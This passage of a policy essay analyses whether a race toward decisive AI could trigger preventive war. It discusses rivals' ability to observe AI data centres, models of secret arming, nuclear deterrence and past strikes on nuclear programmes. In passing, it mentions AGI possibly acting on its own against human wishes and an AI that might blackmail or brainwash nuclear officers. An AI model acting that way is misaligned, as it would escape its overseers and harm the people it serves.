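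Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Kreps, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On that timetable, hardly any of the ambiguous period is left to shorten, and going faster would mostly increase the shift in power in each remaining year. The evidence available in 2026 fits Brundage's timetable better than Kreps's. Rendall and colleagues already describe AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering, and laboratories publish targets for automating their own research. Those targets may slip, and a system that can do most computer work might still not be AGI in Kreps's sense, which requires reasoning and planning independently on matters of strategic consequence. Even so, it seems unwise to rely on a plan that works best if AGI is at least 15 years away.

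Her other assumption is a moderate level of transparency. Governments and rival companies can follow published evaluations, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, even if they cannot see a system's design or training data. This is partly true in 2026, when a rival can learn the general direction of AI development without spies. It is less clear that a government could learn what it most needs to know from these signs. Benchmark scores and computing budgets measure capability, but a government needs to know how the balance of power will change. It could infer little from a steadily rising score about whether the next system will be able to find the last few submarines. A rival that took a smooth curve of scores to mean a smooth shift in power could be surprised.

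Kreps acknowledges that transparency can't be taken for granted. She describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up may find that the other has not, and she says China might see an advantage in secrecy. She proposes small verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. If it does, that would undermine her case, because a fast race in secret would give rivals less time and no better information.

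Even with full transparency, better forecasts would prevent only wars that start from a misjudgment. They would not make the leader's promises easier to believe. Britain fought in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler. If a shared simulation convinced both governments that the chance of a decisive jump next year was 40 per cent, the rival in the example above would have its reason to attack. The crises of the early Cold War became less frequent because both superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, not because their knowledge improved.

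The leader has its own reasons to keep the last stage short and hidden. In the threshold model, the rival attacks when its estimate of h exceeds 28 per cent. If the true figure is 60 per cent and the rival believes it is 10, the rival holds back and the leader probably reaches decisive AI. A laboratory that had published its progress for years would then gain most from going quiet just as its results began to matter most, and a rival that knew this might treat the silence as a warning.

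## What a rival state can see of an AI project

A rival can treat a laboratory's silence as a warning only if it notices the silence. Premise 3 requires the rival to see the leader's progress early and clearly enough to act. Outsiders can see most of the construction behind an AI project, much less of what goes on inside the buildings, and very little of how close the project is to a breakthrough.

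### Buildings, electricity and chips

The largest AI data centre that outsiders have tracked is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The November update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

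Epoch AI, a research group, finds these sites without spies, by reading company announcements, news reports, building permits and social media and then studying satellite images. If it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it calculates the site's power from them. Otherwise it estimates the power from the visible cooling equipment. About 80 per cent of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. New Carlisle could well be from 740 to 1,450 MW, so Colossus 2 may actually be the larger of the two.

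The same methods give some warning of new computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A rival that watches construction should therefore know a year or so ahead that someone is about to have much more computing power. Epoch already lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is due to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

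Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of Chinese data centres, though with less confidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings.

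Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A government with its own satellites and agents should do better, but it could still miss a deliberately hidden site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, an eighth of New Carlisle's capacity. Reactors on some aircraft carriers generate that much, so a secret site might not need the public grid. Even if the site did use the grid, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that monitoring power use requires the cooperation of the utility, which an unfriendly state would not offer.

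*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a training run on 100,000 such chips under the sea is technically feasible, though only in demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but the completed site would be much harder to find. Suppliers might reveal it, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily. That seems right for a one-gigawatt site, though not necessarily for one an eighth of the size.

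### What happens inside

A leader would rarely need a secret site, because it could do its most important work in a building that rivals have already photographed. A data centre can serve customers, train a model and run thousands of AI researchers at the same time, and these uses look much alike from above. Epoch AI cautions that its figures show how much power a site can draw, which may be more than it is using, and that a site may not be devoted entirely to one training run.

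ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a know-your-customer rule, which requires providers to find out who is using their machines. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike that telling them apart would require access to a state's military and economic secrets.

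Outsiders often have to rely on fragmentary evidence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript of remarks attributed to Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. It checks the technical claims against public papers and supply-chain data, and assesses whether the Chinese company Meituan could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Such checks can show that a claim is possible, but not that it is true.

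Released models are better evidence because a rival can test them itself, but they show what a laboratory could do some time ago. Miles Brundage wrote in 2025 that external testing lasted between a few days and a few weeks, according to the reports companies publish with new models. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. The full delay before a rival can test a model is longer than the external testing, and it grows whenever a company postpones a release or limits it to a few customers. A laboratory might not release its best system at all if the system was most valuable for doing research.

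Even a short delay in what a rival sees could matter. In Bostrom's example, once the leader's AI does most of the work of improving itself, the leader is only three months from strong superintelligence. A rival that saw only models three months old would not learn that this stage had begun until the leader had reached strong superintelligence.

Company statements help a rival understand intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that a temporary lead could become a durable one because AI can help make smarter AI. They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Such statements don't give a date. A published estimate of how much of a company's research its models were doing would come closer to what the rival wants to know, but the company would be measuring its own work and outsiders would have trouble checking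 the estimate.

A rival state cannot learn how close an AI project is to a decisive system, because the laboratory doesn't know either. Nuclear inspectors treat about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a first bomb, so if they know a state's stock and how fast it is enriching, they can estimate how many weeks it needs. There is no equivalent measure for AI, because nobody knows how much computing power, or which new idea, would make a system decisive.

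### Secret build-ups and mistaken wars

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) studies shifts in power that begin with a state's decision to arm. If a rival can see that decision perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of attack deters the investment. If it can't, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

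A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a secret project costs a state 2 and brings it 10 if it succeeds. An attack costs the state 10, whether or not it has a project, and always stops the project if there is one. If there is a project, the rival discovers it with probability s and then attacks. If the rival never attacked without evidence, the project would be worth 10(1 − s) − 10s − 2 to the state, or 8 − 20s. This is negative when s is above 0.4, so the state doesn't build and the rival has no reason to attack, even though its information is imperfect.

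Now suppose that s, the chance that the rival detects a project, is 0.3, and that an attack would harm the rival a quarter as much as a finished project would. If the rival never attacked without evidence, the state would build, and if it always did, the state wouldn't. The only stable outcome is therefore for both to act unpredictably. The rival attacks half the time when it has found nothing, which leaves the state indifferent between building and not building, and the state builds about a third of the time. When the rival has found nothing, the chance that a project exists is then one in four, so three out of four attacks made without evidence hit a state that has no project.

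When the losses from attacking are only a tenth as large, nine out of ten of them do. This matches Debs and Monteiro's conclusion that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming.

The secret step costs the leader little in AI, because it is already building data centres for customers. If the step costs 0.5 instead of 2, the rival has to attack seven times out of eight when it has found nothing. These rates only apply if the rival would lose less by attacking than by letting the project finish. If it would lose more in a war with a nuclear-armed leader, it should hold back however little it can see.

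Debs and Monteiro's case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than Western intelligence had thought. They left in 1998, and in October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, although the State Department's analysts dissented. The inspectors returned in November. On 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

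American officials had been surprised once, so they found it easy to read missing evidence as good concealment. Saddam Hussein also had some reason to keep Iran guessing about his weapons. The Bush administration had other reasons for war, as governments usually do, but Iraq shows that a government can attack a programme that does not exist, even with inspectors on the ground. Iraq, unlike a state leading in AI, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

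*Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities and allow for error in their estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know how power will shift. A rival that reasoned this way about AI might stay calm through years of steady progress, and also through the last few months, when it had most to fear.

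### How close a programme seems

In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, a state attacks a rival's nuclear programme only when the bomb seems imminent. They report that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most encounters between arming states and potential attackers turned out. If AI follows the same pattern, the important estimate will be how close the leader is to decisive AI, which outsiders are worst placed to judge.

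In 2002, American intelligence estimated that Iraq probably couldn't make a nuclear weapon until 2007 to 2009 unless it got material from abroad, in which case it could have one within a year. Officials who worried about the second possibility could see the threat as close. An estimate of AI progress would probably also give two timelines, several years on current trends and a few months if the laboratory finds the right method.

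Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation, which seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro. The findings probably differ because the effect depends on how the observer uses the information. Good information deters a state from building if the observer would attack as soon as it saw the decision to build. But if the observer prefers to wait until the last moment, good information makes waiting safer, and the state can start work knowing that nobody will attack for years. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage among the other measures that can backfire in this way.

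The builder may also expect better terms if it stops late. In another article, Bas and Coe find that a deal to end a nuclear programme is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when it seems near success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse the early offer and keep building. An AI leader could likewise use a long, visible approach to demand more for stopping, although it would then have to come close to the point at which its rival attacks.

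### Striking too early and noticing too late

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that mutual assured AI malfunction, the deterrence proposal of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), requires each side to see the other's progress, which neither can do reliably. A state might see its rival stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new model architecture and let its rival gain a decisive advantage.

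A rival state may struggle to judge the progress of an AI project for four reasons. Chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, because new algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025, had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow. Research is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Finally, spying to fill these gaps is itself a provocation.

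A rival that demands stronger evidence before striking will act on fewer false alarms but is more likely to notice a real danger too late. Suppose an intelligence service puts the chance that the leader is close to a decisive system at 5 per cent, and then sees a warning sign that appears in 80 per cent of cases where the leader is close and 10 per cent of cases where it is not. The chance that the danger is real is still only about 30 per cent. A rival willing to attack at one in four, as in the earlier example, would attack on this warning and be wrong about seven times out of ten. If it waited for a stricter sign, which appears in 40 per cent of real cases and 1 per cent of false ones, about two out of three warnings would be right, but it would miss 60 per cent of the real cases.

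A good spy can reduce both errors. If someone inside the project cut false alarms to 1 per cent and the sign still caught 80 per cent of real cases, four out of five warnings would be right. But the leader can also use the spy to mislead its rival. Arnold expects states to hide their progress and spread false reports that understate it, which makes late notice more likely. And if a state suspects that its rival is about to attack because the rival thinks the state is close to decisive AI, the state may attack first. Such a preemptive attack could happen even if neither side was close.

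Espionage also lets a rival steal what it finds. Arnold worries that this will raise tension, since a government can't easily tell a spy who is monitoring its AI from one who is copying it. But Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. If so, tighter security at American laboratories could remove an alternative to war as well as a source of information. Brundage says these laboratories are years from being able to keep out sophisticated state attackers.

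Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility is a danger of racing towards superintelligence, whatever deterrence policy states adopt, and that transparency measures would reduce it. They are probably right on both points, but neither helps a rival that has to act before such measures exist. They also think that AI research that no longer needs people would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving plenty of time for sabotage. A rival can use that time only once it knows that this stage has begun.

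The start of that stage may be almost invisible. A laboratory can move from people using AI in their research to AI doing the research without people, in the same buildings, on the same chips and without publishing anything. A rival that had followed the construction and tested every released model would know by then that it was behind, and roughly how far behind it had been in computing power. Unless it had a source inside, it might still think it had years left.

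## Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

A rival that wrongly thinks it has years left is harmed by the mistake only if the leader's AI does give the leader the upper hand. Under premise 4, the rival believes the AI will do so. James Fearon, whose 1995 article explains why a declining state might attack, now argues that a lead in AI would not be decisive against a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. He may well be right, but a government that disagreed with him could still attack.

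### How AI might overturn the balance of power

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, lists five problems that Mitre identified with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. AGI might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", shift the sources of national power, help people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own against human wishes, and the race to build it might itself be unstable. Only the first two could give one state a decisive lead. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at exploiting weak computer defences that its owner could disable a rival's ability to hit back in cyberspace.

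*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also be safe from nuclear retaliation and could decide the fate of every other state. Only the monopoly is clearly a decisive strategic advantage.

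AI might bring about such a monopoly by locating missile submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers on land. A very good missile defence could then stop any missiles that survived a first strike. The leader might also disable the computers and radio links that the rival's government uses to order a launch.

Economic growth is a slower route to a decisive lead. If AI agents can do skilled work, a country can turn money into labour by buying chips, and its power will depend more on how many chips it has than on how many people. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so its owner wouldn't need to rely on any single weapon. They compare a state with sole control of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is limited because the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed state today, could not have destroyed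 Spanish cities in retaliation.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely for this kind of lead. He thought the country could use part of the lead to make AI safe and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not attack first, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing, or disarm it and overthrow its government, without unacceptable losses. Overthrowing a nuclear-armed government would take something close to a strategic monopoly.

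No one has publicly shown that a decisive AI weapon exists. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They took little comfort from this because a country that had made such a breakthrough would keep it secret.

### Why a nuclear-armed state is hard to disarm

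In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his reply in the Perry World House collection, Fearon draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape this threat, an AI leader would need either a first strike that disarms its rival or a near-perfect defence.

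A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, missile trucks, airborne bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Planners would aim several missiles at each target, so the true odds could be much better. But Fearon also argues that nobody could trust an estimate of the odds, because nobody can rehearse the strike and there are no past cases to learn from. AI could improve simulations of a strike, but it would be hard to tell whether they had become more accurate or more misleading.

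The attacker would also need to be almost certain of success. In the earlier example of preventive war, holding the whole prize forever was worth 10 and a nuclear war might mean a loss of 1,000. With those numbers, even a leader that would win the whole prize by disarming its rival would have to be more than 99 per cent sure of success.

The rival can lower the odds further by building decoys and making choices at random. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose an attack route, no AI will have the information to predict the route before the order goes out. The rival could also hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the great powers could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

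An attack on command systems looks more promising because it needs no missiles. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating these systems more rigorously from outside networks and by using strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. The effects of even a successful attack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. Fearon offers no defense against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the victim's most serious problems.

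A perfect missile defence seems even less likely to Fearon than a disarming strike. The rival could build hypersonic missiles that change course at random, and add decoys. If none of them got through, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities, as criminals already smuggle huge volumes of drugs. Fearon says it would be remarkable for an AI to detect every such attempt.

He uses North Korea to show why economic growth would not be decisive either. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a state like this would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and America's superiority has not made it give up its weapons programme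 or change its other policies much.

North Korea is an imperfect test because its conventional weapons can reach Seoul, which made invading it dangerous even before it had a nuclear bomb. It is also poor and isolated, so its example would not be very reassuring to Chinese or American leaders if losing the AI race meant living like that.

Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A state defending its independence would bid very high, so it could resist both invasion and blackmail. It could not credibly bid as high over a distant island or a trade dispute. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take marginal territory from a nuclear-armed opponent, and mentions that China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

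In his 1995 model's terms, AI would then shift power only a little where a state's survival is at stake, but perhaps a lot in smaller disputes. This removes most of the reason for an all-out preventive war but leaves some reason for sabotage, since a rival might want to avoid losing a long series of smaller disputes, and sabotage would harm it much less than war.

### How firm the limits are

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist makes a stronger claim than Fearon. To find every enemy weapon, an attacker must combine readings from many sensors into one reliable picture, a task known as sensor fusion. Geist argues that sensor fusion may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers, and that the defender can make it arbitrarily harder by adding decoys. If so, the attacker would gain little from a more intelligent system.

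A problem can be intractable in general and still be solvable in the cases that matter. Simplified versions of protein folding, for example, are intractable in the worst case. Generous and colleagues note that predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent accuracy between 1994 and 2016. At that pace, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved a few years later. But a defender, unlike nature, can deliberately choose the cases that are hardest for the attacker, so Geist's argument seems strongest when the defender has had time to prepare.

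Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can know the limits of superintelligence in advance. They suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

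Fearon argues that if AI might do anything physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. This is a good reason not to plan around unlimited AI, but it doesn't rule out a disarming strike. The gorilla comparison justifies assigning some probability to a decisive lead, though it doesn't show that the probability is high.

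Some of Fearon's arguments also hold up better than others against a very intelligent opponent. His confidence in codes and isolated networks depends on nobody finding a way around them, but his arguments about the coin toss and the lack of a rehearsal don't. A superintelligence might be able to work out that a strike would succeed, but the president would still have to take that forecast on trust before ordering the strike.

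His weakest point may be timing. He expects the rival to find countermeasures, but grants that how quickly it does so will depend on politics and organisation. Generous and colleagues are less confident that countermeasures would come in time. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and is due to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. If AI makes research much faster, an opponent might find new ways to defeat these weapons before anyone can modify them. They suggest preparing many kinds of weapon that don't share the same weakness, including some the United States designed but never deployed. They think the United States could then probably always retaliate, but that these preparations would risk a destabilising arms race.

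An attacker also has to build hardware, such as ocean sensors to find submarines and interceptors to stop missiles. But it can copy and use software at once, so an AI lead could probably turn into military power fastest through software attacks on command systems. Fearon expects the effects of such attacks to be temporary.

### Whether a gradual approach can still end in a decisive lead

If AI improves gradually, rivals have years to hide weapons and build decoys, and several projects are likely to be close in capability. A decisive lead might still be possible, as Kaj Sotala argued in *Decisive strategic advantage without a hard takeoff* (2016) and Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

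A short lead can be worth more when technology is advancing faster. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Suppose a leader automates its research and progresses ten times as fast, and its rival does the same six months later. By then the leader has made five years of progress at the old rate, while the rival has made half a year. The rival will now progress as fast as the leader, but it will stay four and a half years of progress behind unless it can copy the leader's work or move faster than the leader.

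A lead of four and a half years may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not come to control the Soviet Union, though its arsenal was small for much of that time. A lead in ideas also takes time to become a lead in weapons. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, and that an army has to make thousands of decisions before it can use the swarm. If the leader is six months ahead in research and both sides need two years to build a new weapon, the leader's monopoly on that weapon lasts six months, however fast the research goes.

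A country with a six-month lead in AI could use it to stop its rival from catching up, for instance by attacking the rival's data centres. It might also use AI to build factories faster. Generous and colleagues think AI could progress so fast that a lead of several months would give one side a massive strategic advantage, and that the gap could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure. They don't explain how a few months would translate into military power.

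The leading models have followed one another closely. Miles Brundage wrote in 2025 that companies' decisions were changing the competitive balance within weeks or months. Generous and colleagues described open models, which anyone can download, as not far behind those of the leading companies. Some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. According to Mitre, the history of military innovation suggests that being able to adopt a technology matters more than being first to invent it, so a state that came second might still gain the advantage.

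However, countries with similar models won't necessarily have similar power. Hendrycks and colleagues think power will depend on both the quality of a state's AI and the number of chips available to run it. A country with an equally good model but a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. Its models might keep up while people did most of the research, then fall behind quickly once AIs did. The leader's advantage might therefore surprise a rival that judged the race by released models.

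### What leaders seem to believe

Premise 4 requires only that the rival's government think Fearon might be wrong. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched now and war would destroy a third of the prize, but decisive AI would guarantee the leader's victory. With a discount factor of 0.9, as before, and the leader setting the terms, the rival should attack if it puts the chance of such a lead within the next year above 22 per cent. A rival that was sure the leader's system would be ready within the year would therefore have reason to attack even if it saw only a 25 per cent chance that Fearon was wrong.

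The threshold rises to a third if war would destroy half the prize. If war would destroy four-fifths of it, even certainty that the lead will be decisive wouldn't make an attack worthwhile. The belief that a lead will be decisive is therefore most dangerous in a government that also believes it can keep an attack limited.

Mitre told the Senate that what nations believe about the advantage of being first could matter as much as the technology. In an essay published by Perry World House, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could create a risk of preemptive war by making both sides quicker to fire in a crisis.

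Fear of losing a deterrent doesn't always lead to an attack. According to Fearon, Russian worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that travels long distances under water, where those defences cannot stop it. Russia could respond with a new weapon instead of an attack because it had time to build one. A rival facing a sudden jump in AI might not have that time.

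RAND has also tested how beliefs affect advice to a president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise led by a simulated national security advisor. Participants read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, then heard that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first recommended a more aggressive response and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. The exercise doesn't show what a real president or China would do, but it suggests that advisers can draw opposite conclusions from the same reports depending on how much they think being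 first matters.

American officials talk as if they believe that being first would settle the matter. Trump has claimed that whoever wins AI wins, and his administration has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance". But as Rendall and colleagues note, the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a lead in AI would be decisive would be unlikely to sell its rival the means of catching up, so by "winning" officials may mostly mean winning markets.

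There is less evidence about China. Rendall and colleagues say that it does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", but they also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, learn what they can through espionage, and then put the technology to better use, in which case an attack would be counterproductive. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

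A government planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce it, so China's public statements can't settle the question. China's leaders could also change their minds quickly. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it, which makes preventive war less likely for now. A gradual approach would supply that evidence over time, and a leader who had never taken the idea seriously might come to believe it within a few months, when there was least time to check it.

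American rhetoric could also persuade Chinese leaders that a lead in AI would be decisive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, warn that expectations of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race. Chinese leaders can hear the US president express that expectation, so they don't have to reach it by studying submarines or sensor fusion.

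## What attacks on weapons programmes achieved, and what an attack on an AI project could achieve

A rival that believes a lead in AI will be decisive still gains nothing from a failed attack. Premise 5 is that an attack would set the leader's project back, with consequences the attacker can bear. No state is known to have attacked an AI project to stop a rival from pulling ahead, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which states have sabotaged and bombed since the Second World War. Most of those attacks seem to have delayed the programmes by a few months to a few years. No state has carried out a major strike on the weapons programme of a nuclear-armed peer.

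### Two threats against China

John F. Kennedy's government seriously considered stopping China from getting a nuclear bomb. In July 1963 Kennedy had Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and American officials then studied sabotage, raids by Chinese Nationalist forces and air strikes, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson recount from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

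Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that an attack would only delay a Chinese bomb, and that the bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of attacking. In September, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the fallout showed that China had used uranium, so a strike planned around plutonium might have missed the more advanced part of the programme.

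In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. The Americans made clear that they would object. By then China had at most a few dozen nuclear weapons and few ways to deliver them to Soviet cities. Its leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing for a time, and they agreed to talks about the border. But China also carried out two nuclear tests that September, so the threat doesn't seem to have slowed its programme.

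Historians disagree about whether the Soviet leaders were bluffing. If they were serious, China's small arsenal probably helped to deter them, and American opposition and the prospect of a long war with a very large country may have done so too. This case is the closest precedent for an attack on a nuclear-armed country that leads in AI, and the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons than China.

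### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before it started running. France had built the reactor, and Israel's government expected Iraq to use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iranian aircraft had attacked the site the previous September and done little damage. The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, condemned the Israeli raid, but Israel suffered little for it, and France never rebuilt the reactor.

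People who call the raid a success point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israelis for making his job easier.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, reaches a more mixed conclusion. In her account, Iraq had been exploring its options before the 1981 raid but had no dedicated weapons programme. After the raid it started one in secret, and because it had lost the reactor it had to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult. Ten years later it was close to having a bomb. Some accounts say the programme's staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000.

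The disagreement is mostly about what Iraq would have done with the reactor. French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it, and several experts doubted that it was well suited to making plutonium. If Iraq would have overcome these obstacles, the raid delayed its weapons programme by years. If not, the raid may have replaced a visible programme that would have failed with a hidden one that nearly succeeded. In either case, it was the 1991 war and the inspections after it, rather than the raid, that stopped the programme.

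The attack on Syria gained much more. In 2007 Israel asked the United States to bomb a building near Deir ez-Zor that both governments believed was a reactor built with North Korean help. George W. Bush refused, partly because American intelligence had found no plant for extracting plutonium and so had little confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. Israel bombed the building that September and said nothing about it in public for more than ten years. Bashar al-Assad, who had never admitted having a reactor, could ignore the attack without losing face. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild. The project had depended on one building that Syria couldn't replace without foreign help.

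Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, caused a shorter delay. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the operation had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, though sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising. Iran did not respond with military force. Hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to Iran disrupted the websites of American banks, though sanctions were another possible motive.

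### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. Iran says it has never wanted a bomb, and American intelligence agencies think it stopped work on a warhead in 2003. Israel's government maintained that Iran was getting too close to a bomb.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) recounts how quickly estimates of the damage diverged. Donald Trump said the sites had been obliterated. Three days later, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay to the nuclear programme at a few months, while the defence secretary spoke of years. The Pentagon then settled on one to two years.

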